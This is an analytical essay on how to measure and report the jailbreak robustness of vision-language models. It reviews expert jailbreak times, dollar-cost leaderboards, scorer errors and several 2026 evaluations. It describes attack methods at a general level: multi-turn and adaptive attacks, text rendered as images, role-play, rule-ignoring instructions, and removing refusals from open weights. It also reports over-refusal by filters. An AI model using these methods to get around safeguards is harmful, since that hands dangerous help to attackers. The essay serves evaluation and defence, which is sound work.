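How much such fragility matters depends on the threat model. Anyone who has an open model's weights can edit its activations, so the model must withstand this kind of attack to count as safely aligned against those people. An attacker with an ordinary account can change only the text and image inputs. Editing the activations can put a model into a state that no input would produce, so a model might fail this test and still resist every image and prompt. A model that withstands one set of internal changes might also still be vulnerable to some input.

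Nearly all of this internal evidence comes from much smaller open models and may not apply to frontier ones. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, a blank image made several commercial models more cautious but made the open Pixtral-12B less cautious. A developer could repeat the internal tests on its own frontier model, but outsiders would have to trust the results unless the developer gave independent testers the same access.

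## Stating robustness as a cost

Even a developer with full access to its own model can't try every attack, so no finite test can show that no attack would work. A test can show that testers didn't find a working attack with a certain amount of effort. Laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes they hold out against an expert with a given set of tools. The rating helps a buyer decide whether a safe is good enough, even though it doesn't mean that nobody can open it.

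The equivalent claim about a VLM is that a certain kind of attacker would probably have to spend at least a certain amount to get harmful help from it.

### What to report

Here are two invented reports of the same test:

- "Our red team found no universal jailbreak."
- "Two people with years of experience attacked the model through an ordinary account, with the developer's filters on. Between them they spent 30 hours, $2,000 and 5,000 attempts on typed and image-based attacks, which they revised after each response. No method worked on more than half of our 70 requests about chemical weapons."

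The shorter report could equally describe ten minutes' work by a beginner. The longer one gives the attackers' skill, access, time, money, number of attempts and range of methods, so readers can compare these attackers with the ones they worry about. It also defines what would have counted as success.

The range of attack methods can greatly change the result, but it is easy to leave out. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 closed models with single prompts and with attacks spread over a conversation. The attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro was about 18% with single prompts and 73% in conversations. For the Claude models, it rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest in conversations, about 8%, so the two methods ranked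 the models differently. Model settings can also change the rate. In conversations, attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, and turning it on cut the rate by more than 40 percentage points.

When a search fails, testers can use its length to set a lower bound on the average time an attacker would need to find a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker has the same small chance of finding one in every hour, and needs *T* hours on average. The chance of finding nothing in *H* hours is e^(−*H*/*T*). Setting this equal to 5% gives a *T* of about *H*/3, so from the 30 hours in the example, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that such attackers would need more than 10 hours on average. Real attackers learn as they go or run out of ideas, so their chance isn't constant.

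### Hours of expert work

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures robustness by how long the institute's experts take to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its experts found such a jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested.

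| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

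In the first row, the experts used an already public vulnerability to break the older system, which then complied with 98% of their requests. The newer system required a new, more complex attack, which worked 89% of the time. The institute notes that compliance isn't the same as risk, because an answer may be wrong or useless to a novice.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The comparison has only one time for each system, and each time depends partly on luck. If two systems were equally hard to break and the chance of success were constant over time, the second would take at least *r* times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + *r*). That is about 2% for a ratio of 42 and about 9% for the tenfold gap between developers. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the ratio of 42, but the true ratio could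 be much smaller or larger than 40. The change in the kind of attack needed is stronger evidence of progress than the exact ratio.

More capable models resisted attacks slightly better than less capable ones. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of general capability, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

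The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. The weak correlation doesn't prove this, because the analysis didn't measure effort. The third row of the table is stronger evidence. A single model, with the same general capability throughout, took 10 minutes to break for some requests and 5 hours for others. Part of that gap may come from the subject of the requests, since the institute points out that developers can block a topic more easily when it has few harmless uses. But companies have also concentrated their defences on biological misuse.

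Access matters because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any separate monitor. The developer can't repair copies already downloaded, as FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, notes in its *Security Stress Test* of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Later tests of single models

The UK AI Security Institute's list of safeguards research up to late November 2026 contains no newer comparison of attack times, but some reports cover individual models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

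According to Penligent, a security company citing OpenAI's system card, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that non-biological requests took on an earlier model, so protection against cyber misuse may have improved. We can't be sure, because the models differ and the earlier requests may not have concerned cyber misuse.

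OpenAI also reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Few attackers could match that. But a measure of effort is informative only if readers also know what the search found and which weaknesses remained after the fixes.

### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of an attack in dollars. Their team at FAR.AI built attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined components at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. The team ran all 1,500 on four commercial models in June and July 2026.

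An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five areas. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on 8 requests per area. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
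|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and ten jailbreaks that are minor variations on one idea aren't really ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first:

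cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

This attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Each survivor is tested on 95 more, making 103 in all, and must work on at least 75%. As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates survive the short test and 2% pass both. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries an average of 50 candidates to find one that passes both tests, which costs $17.50. If the successful candidates are so alike that the correction is 2, the estimate doubles to $35.

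The formula would divide by zero when no candidate succeeds, so the researchers use the same kind of bound as for a run of failed attempts. They assume that the pool could have been expected to contain about three successes. With 1,000 candidates, an attacker would then have to try about 333 on average, which gives an estimated cost of $14,200.

That figure is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay less. If 3 candidates in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. The bound also depends on the size of the search. If the researchers had tried 2,000 candidates without success, the bound would have been roughly twice as high for the same model. They report $14,200 for every combination of model and area in which no candidate worked, so readers can't tell from it whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6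 Sol.

Dollar costs also change with the price of using a model. If a company halved its prices, breaking its model would cost half as much, even though the model was no weaker. The costs also exclude the work of building the toolkit, so FAR.AI warns that they are not a market price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area, which FAR.AI calls the model's weakest. The more careful estimate for the same area is $206, the highest of the four areas in which Grok failed. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they aren't reliable for ranking the areas.

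### Images and filters

The only images the researchers used were pictures of text. Each attack could use at most one of 17 transformations, some of which turned words into an image. They didn't test photographs, images optimised to cause a failure, or requests that become harmful only when text and picture are combined, and they don't report results for the image attacks separately. The leaderboard is therefore mainly evidence about how these models handle written requests.

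The researchers used each company's ordinary commercial interface, so external filters were on throughout. They also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and measured the share the interface blocked before the model generated anything. The table gives those shares, averaged over the two sets of requests, with the careful attacker's estimated costs for the two weaker models.

| Area | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | Claude Fable 5, blocked |
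|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5 had no opportunity to refuse a plain request, so its result reveals little about the model's own training. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the same underlying model is available to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. The leaderboard didn't measure refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic says it set Fable 5's filters to block a wider margin of borderline requests than before, and that they block more harmless requests as a result.

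GPT-5.6 Sol's results are more informative about the model. Its interface blocked few plain requests about chemicals, explosives or radiological and nuclear threats, yet no attack in those areas passed the 75% mark. The model's own refusals may explain this, but OpenAI also has checks that act later. NeuralTrust, another security company, describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations and can pause an answer as the model produces it.

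Biology was the only area in which filters blocked most plain requests to Grok and Gemini. It was also the only area in which random search found no universal jailbreak of either model. This suggests that the filters provided the protection.

Scoring errors could also explain why no universal biology jailbreaks were found for Grok and Gemini. People checked 600 responses and found that the automated scorer had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those rates applied to every attack, one would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, the mark for a universal jailbreak. In biology, the scorer missed 33% of real successes, so an attack that worked every time would score only about 67%. The error rate is probably lower for very effective attacks, since ten expert attacks did pass the mark in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of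 universal biology jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini is weaker evidence of protection than it appears.

Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the zeros for OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers had people check 100 random attempts on GPT-5.5 and 100 on Claude Opus 4.7, both earlier models, and the final count of real successes was zero for each.

### Why some of the resistance is real

Of the 500 expert attacks, 77% were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 46% were universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the attacks could break current frontier models. None was a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. If random search had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol as often as it did against Gemini, 1.8% of the time, the chance of a thousand independent attacks all failing would have been less than one in ten million. The attacks aren't independent because they share components, but that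 can hardly explain such a large difference.

This is the strongest evidence that some frontier systems really do resist jailbreaks. It also supports the institute's view that resistance comes from deliberate work. Anthropic and OpenAI had been adding and improving layers of defence for about a year, and their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack in the set. Grok's developer made narrower progress. The expert attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3 and none that worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas.

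### How the price can fall

A cost is a lower bound only for the methods the testers searched. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, which they consider more effective against the best-defended models but too expensive to run at this scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports their view that adaptive attacks are more effective. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked on those two models, and most successful attacks were adaptive.

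Two estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 differ widely. FAR.AI's search found none, which corresponds to a cost of over $14,000. The institute's experts had found one for cyber misuse in six hours, which would have cost $3,000 even at an assumed $500 an hour. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the institute's attack, so the two teams may not have tested the same system, but neither estimate would have reliably predicted the other.

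A single discovery can suddenly reduce the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. In February 2026, the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is one of the adaptive methods that the leaderboard leaves out. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the model identified software vulnerabilities for them. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit them. After learning of their report, the US government issued an export control directive three days after the model's release. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 a month later, after Anthropic had reviewed the bypass and redeployed the model.

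People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed one shortly after the launch and that Anthropic denied it was real.

A jailbreak can take much longer to find than to use. Someone may spend seven hours developing an attack and then publish it, and others can copy it in minutes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately. A developer can make the attack harder again by fixing the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually do this once they know about a jailbreak, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A stated cost therefore needs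 a date and a model version. All four models in FAR.AI's July results have newer rivals or successors. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers tests that included several of these newer models, and reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Finally, the leaderboard covers five areas of severe harm, where developers have the most reason to invest in safeguards. Timm and colleagues argue that a model with weak safeguards in these areas probably has weak ones elsewhere too. But strong safeguards in these areas don't imply strong ones elsewhere. The institute found that the model that took 5 hours to break on biological requests took only 10 minutes on others. A high cost for biological weapons is therefore little evidence of how the same model handles fraud, harassment or self-harm, and a claim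 that the model is safely aligned in general needs a separate cost for each kind of harm the claim covers.

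## Applying the checks to published evaluations

Few published evaluations of VLMs state how much effort an attacker would need to break the model. Most give a safe rate or an attack success rate for a list of prompts, and readers have to work out what produced that rate. The evidence available to them varies widely. The three examples here, all from 2026, are an academic comparison of rival models, a study that followed models from one release to the next, and a developer's report on its own models.

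### A "strong and balanced" model

Ma and colleagues, who called GPT-5.2 "strong and balanced" in January 2026, tested five VLMs on images in two stages. The first stage used 4,852 harmful requests from four public benchmarks, with no added attack. These included memes that imply a harmful message, sets of pictures that become harmful only in combination, and innocent-looking text paired with an innocent-looking picture. The second stage used 8,138 prompts from three public collections of attacks.

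VLJailbreakBench contains text-image pairs that AI models refined through adversarial dialogue. JailbreakV-28K adapts templates from text jailbreaks, and MM-SafetyBench relies on misleading pictures. The researchers replayed all these attacks unchanged, so they were fixed attacks in this test, regardless of how they were first made.

The table shows the share of responses that Qwen3Guard, an open judge model, classified as safe. The first two columns of figures are averages over the benchmarks and over the attack collections.

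| Model | No attack, average | Attack, average | VLJailbreakBench | JailbreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 97.2% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.3% | 78.9% | 60.6% | 86.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.0% | 68.3% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 85.3% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72.0% | 58.7% | 41.7% | 55.6% | 78.8% |

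GPT-5.2's lead is evidence in its favour. The attacks in VLJailbreakBench were strong enough to get unsafe responses from Gemini 3 Pro 38% of the time and from Doubao 58% of the time. If GPT-5.2 had been as vulnerable as Gemini, about 1,050 of the 2,738 prompts would have succeeded, but only 40 did. GPT-5.2 therefore had some protection against these prompts that the other four models lacked.

The MM-SafetyBench scores are less impressive because every model did fairly well. The 5,040 prompts are 1,680 requests in three versions each, so there are fewer than 5,040 independent trials. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.4%, only about four points below GPT-5.2. Yet the attacker that Cui and colleagues trained succeeded against the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro on most of the same requests, although its exact score is in doubt. A score in the nineties on MM-SafetyBench therefore doesn't guarantee much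 resistance to an attacker that adapts.

### Safer under attack

GPT-5.2 scored about five points higher with the attacks than without them. It gave unsafe responses to about 377 of the 4,852 plain requests (7.8%) and 306 of the 8,138 attack prompts (3.8%). Attacks are meant to make harmful help more likely, so we need to explain why these seem to have made it less likely.

The attack collections may contain more obviously harmful requests than the plain benchmarks. The plain benchmarks include subtle harm, such as the memes, on which GPT-5.2 had its lowest score, 88.7%. Alternatively, jailbreak templates may have become so familiar that they make the model more likely to refuse. Sending the same requests with and without the attack would distinguish these explanations, but the two stages used different requests.

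Ma and colleagues noticed a similar rise for Grok 4.1 Fast, from 68.0% to 68.3%. (Grok's three attack scores actually average 69.0%.) They took this rise as a sign of "shallow guardrail behavior", but took GPT-5.2's much larger rise as a sign of exceptional robustness. Grok's scores are far lower, so the two models may well deserve different verdicts, but a rise can't be evidence of weak guardrails in one model and of robustness in the other.

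They also suggest that GPT-5.2 has learned its safety rules at the level of meaning and doesn't depend on brittle filters. The image scores can't establish this because Qwen3Guard counts a response as safe if it refuses or is harmless for any other reason. A misread picture or a block by an external filter could therefore raise the score. The image results don't separate these outcomes or include a refusal rate.

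Some of the errors may instead be safe responses counted as unsafe. In one example the researchers give of a successful attack, a user posing as a cybersecurity student asked GPT-5.2 how phishing emails persuade people. GPT-5.2 listed urgency, fear of loss and the use of a trusted brand. Banks give customers roughly the same information in fraud warnings. If many of the 306 responses counted as unsafe are like this one, GPT-5.2's true failure rate on these prompts is lower than 3.8%.

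### What "balanced" refers to

Ma and colleagues call GPT-5.2 "balanced" because its scores are similarly high across different safety tests. They plot the scores on a chart with one axis for each test and look for a large, symmetrical shape. A reader could easily misread "balanced" to mean that the model refuses harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones.

None of the axes measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. The researchers write that GPT-5.2 avoids over-refusal, but they give no refusal rate for harmless requests with images. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether the model is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or refuses readily.

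The multilingual axis measures how well each model labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, in up to 17 languages per dataset, rather than whether the model itself refuses harmful requests. GPT-5.2 scored 77.5% on a measure that combines missed harm with false alarms. This score is useful mainly to a company that wants an automatic moderator.

### The same model under text attacks

The strongest evidence against calling GPT-5.2 robustly aligned comes from the same researchers' tests of typed requests. They tried 30 black-box attacks with each of 100 harmful requests, and this time some of the attacks adapted to the target over several turns. GPT-5.2 resisted every attack for only 6 of the 100 requests. No other model did better, and Qwen3-VL and Doubao scored zero.

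Ma and colleagues found that fixed templates had limited success overall, while adaptive attacks over several turns were consistently effective. This makes their expectation that GPT-5.2 would also withstand adaptive attacks with images hard to defend. These text attacks are also evidence against GPT-5.2's safety as a VLM, since it accepts typed requests.

The figure of 94 broken requests may be too high. The researchers scored each attack with the method that came with it, so each request had 30 chances to produce a false alarm. If each method wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses, independently of the others, about 79 requests in 100 would show at least one success even if no attack had worked.

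A narrower count, limited to the three most effective attacks, is more convincing. At least one of them succeeded on 63 of the 100 requests. With three attacks per request, the same 5% error rate would produce false successes on about 14 requests. These attacks might have ranked highest because their scoring methods were lenient, but that effect would have to be very large to account for all 63 successes.

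The researchers also used Qwen3Guard to judge every text response. It classified 80.8% of GPT-5.2's responses as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it must have labeled at least 26.5% as both refusals and unsafe. Perhaps GPT-5.2 often began with a refusal and then helped anyway, as the researchers saw in some responses from other models, or perhaps Qwen3Guard flagged many genuine refusals because they mentioned a harmful subject. Having people read a hundred or so of these responses would show which was more common and how far to trust Qwen3Guard's scores on images.

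In the January 2026 image tests, as scored by one automated judge, GPT-5.2 resisted three published collections of fixed image attacks much better than four rival models did. These results don't show how well it resists attacks that adapt, or how well it balances safety with helpfulness.

### One set of prompts, eight models

A single round of tests can't show whether models are getting safer, so Ford, Van Doren and Dix sent the same prompts to four VLMs and later to four newer or larger models from the same developers (*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). The researchers work at Appen, a company that supplies human-made data for AI.

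Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, using techniques such as scrambled text, role-play and instructions to ignore earlier rules. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half made the same requests with an image. In 89 of the image prompts, the harmful text was inside the picture. Another 211 paired harmful text with a harmless picture, and 63 paired a harmful picture with neutral or ambiguous text. Each model answered each prompt once, with no follow-up.

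People then rated every response on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written it. Seventeen raters gave 47,408 ratings in the first phase, and twelve gave 34,848 in the second. The raters also marked generic refusals, such as "I can't help with that", separately from harmless answers that engaged with the request.

In the table, the success rate is the share of ratings of mild harm or worse. The last two columns come from the published counts of ratings.

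| Model | Success, all prompts | Success with image | Success, text only | Moderate harm or worse | Generic refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 9% | 30% | 15.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% | 26% | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | 5% | 12% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 19% | 20% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 61% | 63% | 53.4% | 2.1% |
| Pixtral Large | 55% | 50% | 60% | 43.4% | 0.8% |
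| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 47% | 31% | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen Omni | 34% | 35% | 33% | 26.9% | 40.0% |

The success rates here are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different figures for the first phase, such as GPT-4o's 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, but these don't match the counts of ratings.

Ford and colleagues conclude that attacks became more successful against the GPT and Claude models and slightly less successful against the other two families, a pattern they call alignment drift. Their finding is a useful warning against assuming that each new release is safer, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on how harmful a response must be for the attack to count as a success.

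### Mild harm and serious harm

The whole increase in harmful ratings for GPT models came from mild harm, which rose from 4.0% of ratings to 13.9%. On the researchers' scale, a mildly harmful response has a "minor, negligible impact". The rate of at least moderate harm fell from 15.2% to 12.7%, and ratings of extreme harm fell from 5.2% to 1.4%.

The change in refusals probably explains much of this. GPT-4o gave a generic refusal 62.8% of the time, and GPT-5 almost never did. Harmless answers that engaged with the request made up 73% of the ratings of GPT-5, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. We would expect this shift because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers. A model that discusses a harmful subject gives raters more to object to than one that says only "I can't help with that", so ratings of mild harm become more common even if serious help becomes rarer.

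For Claude, the increase remains under the stricter standard. Ratings of at least moderate harm rose from 5.7% to 8.2%. Claude models still had the lowest rates in both phases by either standard.

Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm scores to a high refusal rate, but their counts contradict this. GPT-4o and both Qwen models gave generic refusals more often than either Claude model. About 79% of the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were for harmless answers that weren't generic refusals. Some of these answers may have been refusals in more individual wording, which the raters' label wouldn't cover, but not all of them can be the kind of refusal that the paper describes.

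Refusals also help to explain the changes in how models handled images. Attacks with images succeeded against GPT-4o 9% of the time, compared with 30% for text. The study's statistical model estimates that GPT-4o had an 83% chance of giving a generic refusal with an image and a 40% chance without one. GPT-4o may have recognised harm better when it came with a picture, or it may have refused more whenever a picture was present, as GPT-4o mini did with a blank one. The study included no harmless requests, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. In GPT-5, generic refusals nearly disappeared for both kinds of prompt, and so did the gap between the image and text success rates.

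The text and image versions of a prompt also don't always match closely. In one pair from the instructions to the red-teamers, the text version is a request to explain why COVID-19 was a hoax, while the image version is a request to describe a hospital scene with a message on a monitor. A model might reasonably treat these as different requests.

### Two panels of raters

Keeping the prompts the same removes one source of change, but the raters changed too. The appendix lists 29 raters, the sum of the two phases' panels of 17 and 12, so apparently nobody rated responses in both phases. The statistical model allows for differences in raters' strictness, but if the panels had no members in common, it can't fully separate the effect of a stricter second panel from that of more harmful responses.

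A second panel that was stricter about everything would have raised the scores of all four families, but the Pixtral and Qwen scores fell. It is harder to rule out a panel that was stricter only about mild harm, which would mostly have affected models whose answers lie near the border between harmless and mildly harmful. Raters disagreed most often at that border. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.94 for GPT-4o but only 0.28 for GPT-5.

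A later study by the same group, comparing English and Spanish, suggests how much a new panel can matter. Its English-speaking raters found at least mild harm in about 18% of GPT-5's responses and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, compared with 27% and 19% here. Both studies used 363 scenarios, probably the same ones. If so, a different panel and perhaps a fresh set of responses changed the rates by 8 or 9 points. The drift that Ford and colleagues report is about as large, at 8 points for GPT and 10 for Claude.

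To avoid this problem, the second panel could have re-rated a few hundred of the first phase's responses, mixed in with the new ones. If the new panel also gave GPT-4o's old responses a success rate of 27%, the apparent drift would come from the raters.

### When the prompts become familiar

If testers use the same prompts, raters and settings for each release, they can attribute a change in the success rate to the model. If they write new prompts each time, the change could also be due to the new prompts being harder or easier.

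The disadvantage grows with time, because later safety training can cover prompts once they are public or a developer has received them through its commercial service. Ford and colleagues limited this risk by publishing only a sample of their prompts, but they sent all of them to every developer's service in the first phase.

A fall in the success rate is harder to interpret than a rise, because training on the test prompts would lower the rate. Such training could explain the falls for Pixtral and Qwen, although nothing in the study indicates that it happened. Setting aside the change of raters, the increase in moderate and serious harm for Claude is therefore more informative than the decrease for Pixtral.

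A tester can keep the advantage and reduce the disadvantage by adding new prompts at each release and running them on the old model as well. Suppose the original prompts succeed 40% of the time on the old model and 10% on its successor. New prompts, written with the same strategies after the successor's release, also succeed 40% of the time on the old model. If they succeed 12% of the time on the successor, the improvement extends well beyond the original prompts. If they succeed 35% of the time, most of the improvement was limited to prompts the developer could have seen.

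The study's rankings are its best-supported result. Within each phase, the same panel rated all four models on the same prompts, and Claude ranked as the least harmful and Pixtral as the most both times. The study also shows that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave far fewer generic refusals than their predecessors, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-4o.

### A developer's report on current models

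Developers have since replaced most of the models in these two studies. For a current model, readers often have to start with the developer's system card, which describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update dated 7 October, is one of the newest.

OpenAI's update has sections on safe completions (safe partial answers), challenging prompts and vision. Its robustness sections cover jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. The section names show only what OpenAI tested, so a reader also has to look at how it ran each test.

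A safety claim about a VLM needs results for ordinary typed requests, ordinary requests with images, typed jailbreaks and jailbreaks with images. When a report discusses vision and jailbreaks separately, jailbreaks with images are easy to overlook. The report covers them only if the testers designed some of the image prompts to get past the safety training or included images in some of the jailbreaks. Good scores on the other kinds of request are weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks with images. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3 Pro responded safely to 95.1% of requests that combined innocent-looking text and pictures, but to only 61.6% of the prompts in VLJailbreakBench.

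Comparing successive releases is also difficult because developers change their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for earlier models may differ from those in previous cards. In September, OpenAI (2026) corrected some health results in its card for GPT-6 Astra because it had set up the tests wrongly. It had also updated some of its alignment tests, and it gave Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

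Corrections and better tests are welcome, but they mean that scores from successive cards can't be compared directly. Suppose a July card gives one model a safe rate of 95% and an October card gives its successor 97%. If the October test is easier and the older model would score 98% on it, the successor is worse. Rerunning the older model on the new test, as OpenAI did with Astra's alignment tests, solves the problem. Using a fixed set of prompts, as Ford and colleagues did, also solves it until models' training covers those prompts.

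A model's name may not identify what a developer tested. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. Two different models then had the same name, and OpenAI distinguished them by month in its system card. An outsider who tried to reproduce a result from the July version in ChatGPT after the update would have tested the wrong model.

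### What an outsider would still need

To judge whether a developer's image and jailbreak scores support a claim of safe alignment, an outsider would need at least the following:

- The number of prompts behind each percentage, where they came from, and whether safety training included them or close relatives of them.
- Success rates for jailbreaks with images, separately for fixed and adaptive attacks, with the number of attempts that each attacker made.
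- The share of failed attacks that the model refused, misread or answered safely, and the share that a filter stopped.
- Refusal rates for harmless requests with images that resemble the harmful ones.
- The scorer's error rates, from a sample of responses that people have checked.
- The exact version of the model, and the previous version's results on the same test.

A developer could publish most of this without revealing any dangerous prompts. Independence is harder to provide, because the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. Outside testers could run a private set of prompts on the version the developer plans to release. They would need the filters switched off for part of the test and permission to publish what they found.

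The table compares the evaluations on each check. For the two academic studies, "not met" means the design didn't include the check, and "not reported" means the published results don't give the information. For OpenAI's update, the table lists the sections to read for the answer, because a section title can't show whether a test meets the check.

| Check | Ma and colleagues, image tests | Ford and colleagues | Sections to read in OpenAI's update |
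|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the attacks can find weaknesses | Partly met | Partly met | Jailbreaks |
| Breakdown of failed attacks by type | Not met | Partly met | Safe Completions, Vision |
| Error rates for the scorer | Not reported | Partly met | Vision, Jailbreaks |
| Refusal rates for harmless requests with images | Not reported | Not met | Vision |
| Same requests in matched forms | Not met | Partly met | Vision |
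| Attacks that adapt to the target | Not met | Not met | Jailbreaks, Multiturn Jailbreak Evaluations |
| Comparison with and without safety training | Not met | Not met | Model Data and Training |
| Time or money that an attacker would need | Not reported | Not reported | Jailbreaks |
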